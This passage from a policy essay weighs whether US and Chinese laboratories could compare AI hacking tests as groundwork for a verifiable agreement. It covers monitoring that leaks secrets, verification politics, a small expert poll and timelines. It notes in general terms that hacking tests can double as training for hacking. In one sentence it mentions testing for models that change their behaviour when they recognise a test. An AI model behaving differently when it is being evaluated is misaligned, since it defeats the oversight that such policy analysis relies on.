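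### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better instruments sometimes reduce the need for access, but Daley worries that the same analysis that detects cheating also extracts secrets from harmless-looking data. Suppose an agreement required each company to report its best unreleased model's hacking score every month. If the score jumped after five flat months, a rival would know roughly when a new model had finished training. By adding records of power use, hiring and chip deliveries, the rival could estimate when to expect the next one. It could also store the reports and reanalyze them later with stronger AI.

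A government that foresaw this would report less. Its rival would then be less sure of compliance, and critics in the rival's capital would demand more access, which would revive the fear of spying. So a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

Daley proposes making the compliance signal separable from the secret, a property he calls filterability. Inspectors would receive the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. In the example, companies could report only when they planned a release, instead of monthly, and state whether the score was below, inside or above the agreed band. Confidential testing would serve the same purpose. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach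 would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

This objection applies to building a monitoring system hastily, and it is weaker against comparing test methods. The two laboratories could use the comparison to study how much can be learned from a score report. They could do this with less risk on an open model than on a private one.

### A test that doubles as a training course

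AI tests carry a risk that seismographs didn't. A hacking test consists of tasks and a program that checks whether each attack worked, which is close to what a developer needs to train a model to hack. The model tries each task many times, the program marks the successes, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Sharing elicitation methods carries a similar risk.

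Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, agrees that testing for an ability can come close to building it. He would weigh the safety gained against the capability gained. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

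The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure either quantity so precisely. It also matters which ability improves, since a 2% gain in arithmetic would not make a model more dangerous, but the same gain in designing pathogens might outweigh almost any benefit. Still, the comparison helps sort what the governments might share. Rules for counting attempts and calculating margins of error would barely help an attacker. Retired tasks would help a little, while current tasks and elicitation tools could help a lot.

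Both sides could also gain from joint work. American researchers have worked on severe risks for longer, but Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators have four years' experience requiring companies to register and test models. Each government would learn how carefully the other had thought about a risk. Sheehan doesn't expect either to believe the other's promises, but he thinks officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and race accordingly.

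Premise 5 is therefore fairly safe for written methods and published models. It is weaker for current tasks and private models, where a later agreement would most need it to hold.

### Who decides that verification is adequate

A good method won't help a negotiator whose government has already decided that verification is impossible. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, this is the closest thing to an official American standard.

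Someone still has to decide which violations are significant and how much time is enough. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out the hypothetical clause, because no government can recall a model's weights after an illegal release. Officials who applied it more loosely might accept a test that caught most dangerous models before release.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want an accord and believe that workable verification will not cost too much. Opponents of an accord use the real difficulties of verification to block it. The US Senate's 1999 debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty fits this account. Opponents repeatedly cited doubts about verification, which surprised many people because the treaty included an elaborate monitoring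 system. The Federation of American Scientists noted that opponents of test bans had been making such claims for 45 years.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, offers some evidence that riskier treaties have more intensive verification. It scores a range of treaties on how intensive their verification is, and high-risk treaties average about 14 points more than low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, scores 36.5, above the high-risk average. The paper finds that politics explains such exceptions better than risk does.

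Coe and Vaynman instead think domestic arguments over verification become so bitter because inspections that would satisfy one country's hawks would endanger the other country. If they are right, a better technical design can make an agreement possible, whereas Gallagher's view implies that opponents may respond to a better design by demanding stricter verification. The 1987 missile treaty at least partly supports Coe and Vaynman. The history of the test bans supports Gallagher, since governments kept testing underground for decades after seismologists could monitor a ban as well as Washington had once demanded.

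Shared testing could make it harder to exaggerate doubts about verification. Daley proposes that experts try to defeat a verification system under assumptions both sides have accepted in advance, disclose who funded them, and have others repeat their tests. They would publish their conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods of evasion secret. A politician who claimed that the two countries could never agree on a hacking score would then have to address the measured difference between their scores. But that difference might also help the politician, because if the laboratories' first results were nine points apart, opponents of an agreement would quote the gap long after the testers had found its cause.

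Political openings are also hard to predict. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can enable arms control. Testing methods that were already finished would be useful in such a period, but Premise 6 also requires someone in office who wants to use them.

### Exchange without a negotiation

Several supporters of talks would not make a later agreement their goal. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share information about threats and helpful practices. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. He accepts that his approach may not be enough, and that the governments would then have to adapt quickly.

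At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan said the two sides could discuss, for example, tests for loss of control and for models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework at this stage. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data. Comparing tests would be one way to start collecting that data.

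MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, go further in separating exchange from bargaining. They say the dialogue should not become a negotiation in which one side gives something up in return for the other's action, or even aim at shared norms. They allow that red lines and restrictions on releases might enter the talks eventually, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. As they see it, each government already favoured that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

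*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, recommends talking but signing nothing. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. It opposes enforceable limits because a country that kept them would fall behind one that cheated, and it sees no AI equivalent of tonnage, which navies used to measure warships. That objection would be somewhat weaker if joint work produced a measure both countries trusted, but the hacking tests of 2026 are far from providing one.

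All these proposals can succeed without premise 6. If American testers improve their protocol after seeing a Chinese one, the exchange has done what Sheehan wants, even if no negotiator hears of it. But nobody is obliged to consider the results, which is how the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium measurements went unused.

Keeping the exchange separate from bargaining may also be difficult. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for chips. But the two governments held the first session of the dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times, and officials routinely trade concessions in such talks.

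### The fear of being held in second place

Many Chinese commentators suspect that limits on AI would preserve an American lead. Their suspicion grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial.

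Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In the same article, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the appeal to slow down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. The newspaper presumably chose experts who shared its view, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a similar pattern in American policy. In *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha, she says American controls under Biden shifted from single products to the whole process by which China builds advanced AI.

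These comments are about slowdowns and export controls, not shared testing. Cai supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods. But *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May she also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. The invented clause would restrict those models, so a Chinese negotiator could welcome the exchange and still reject the clause it was supposed to prepare for.

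Whether a limit would keep China behind depends on its form. Suppose the best American models score 80% on a test and the best Chinese models score 60%. A pause on training would preserve the 20-point gap. A common ceiling of 80% would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited. A ban on publishing the weights of models that score above 60% would hardly affect American companies that keep their weights private, but it would stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models.

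A shared test can't settle which of these is fair, but it could reduce the argument over how large the gap is. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. In May, CAISI had used other tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. A government that believed the first estimate would have less reason to fear a freeze than one that believed the second, but it might also see less reason to stop when it had nearly caught up.

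### A poll of thirteen people

Kimmel tried to find out which topics would be politically viable in an official US–China dialogue on AI safety. He asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, both for importance and for the chance of meaningful progress. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and the other was six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety.

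Both groups generally thought cooperation valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

- the risk that models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
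- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The poll is too small to rank the topics with any confidence. If 50% is the middle of the scale, an average of 3.14 among seven people would count as feasible, but if one person lowered a rating by two points, the average would fall to 2.86 and reverse the result. Kimmel also found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, and none of the former officials were from the Chinese government.

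The difference between the groups is still informative, because the former officials had seen agreements fail. China suspended several dialogues, including climate talks, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking intended to help their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. A limit based on a test score would avoid the need to judge intent, but another crisis over Taiwan could still disrupt the testers' meetings.

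Kimmel still favours starting, with a working group on one or two subjects that begins with easy exchanges of information. The results seem to conflict mildly with the case for hacking tests. Weapons risks ranked near the top, but tests for them are harder to share safely and rely on stand-ins for the real danger. The governments might have to practise on hacking tasks even though their political interest lay mainly in biology.

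### False assurance and lock-in

If the governments overcame all this and adopted a common test, they might trust it too much. R Street points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Officials who had spent years on an AI dialogue could likewise be slow to question a test result that suited them.

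The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification procedure, so it mainly shows the danger of an agreement without tests. But a test can also mislead if it replaces other checks. Suppose ten of every hundred new models are dangerous and the agreed test catches eight of them. A government that dropped its own test to save money would miss the other two. If it kept its own test, and that test caught 80% of the dangerous models the agreed test missed, the expected number missed would fall to 0.4. The agreed test should therefore add to national testing, and each report should state which dangers the test did not cover.

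A poor measure can also become hard to abandon. R Street gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, the other members had spent years designing their fleets around the treaty. Coe and Vaynman view the interwar naval limits more favorably, because they held down spending on large warships for more than a decade and governments could verify them through espionage. Both accounts can be true, since a limit may save money for years and still leave its members badly prepared when it collapses.

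AI laboratories could become attached to a test in a similar way. Their staff would learn its tools, companies would train models with its tasks in mind, and officials would want each year's scores to be comparable with the last. But while the two governments are only exchanging methods, they can easily drop a bad test. They could set each version to expire after six months unless both laboratories renewed it. A lapse would be much more serious once a legal limit depended on the test, so there is reason to practise replacing tests before signing an agreement.

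### Twenty years or one

The Group of Scientific Experts had about twenty years to prepare its monitoring system, but AI negotiators may have far less time. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed development. Before that update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this quickly are a weak basis for a timetable, but a government can't safely assume they are wrong.

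Delay is the most serious objection to premise 6. Asia Society expects an official arrangement for comparing tests to take at least one to two years. If that forecast is right, the laboratories might still be settling their token budgets when much stronger models arrive. Those models could make the agreed tasks obsolete or change what each government hopes to gain from an agreement.

The laboratory work itself need not take years. The international network ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024, though with friendly governments and simple questions. With political permission, American and Chinese testers could compare their results on open models to a timetable like this:

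- **Within one month:** each government names a laboratory, and the two exchange the test protocols they have already published.
- **Within three months:** both laboratories test the same models and exchange scores.
- **Within six months:** they repeat the test and send officials a joint report that includes any disagreement they could not explain.

In the meantime, American officials could invite public comments on what the dialogue should cover, as Kimmel notes they did for a new trade board after the May summit. Six months of work would show whether the two countries can obtain similar scores at all, though it would not produce a verifiable limit. Negotiators would then know early whether to build on hacking tests or turn to computation, which would be more useful if the timetable is short.

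Regular meetings would be weak evidence that governments were using the work, since both sides may have reasons to talk and do nothing. It would be stronger evidence if CAISI or its Chinese counterpart changed its own protocol after the laboratories reported a disagreement. A request for a score produced by the joint method would be stronger still if it came from an agency with power over releases, such as China's internet regulator. If the work continued through a crisis that stopped other talks, that would also show that both governments valued it. If each report led only to a request for another study, or if one side made the next meeting depend on chip exports, premise 6 would probably not hold.
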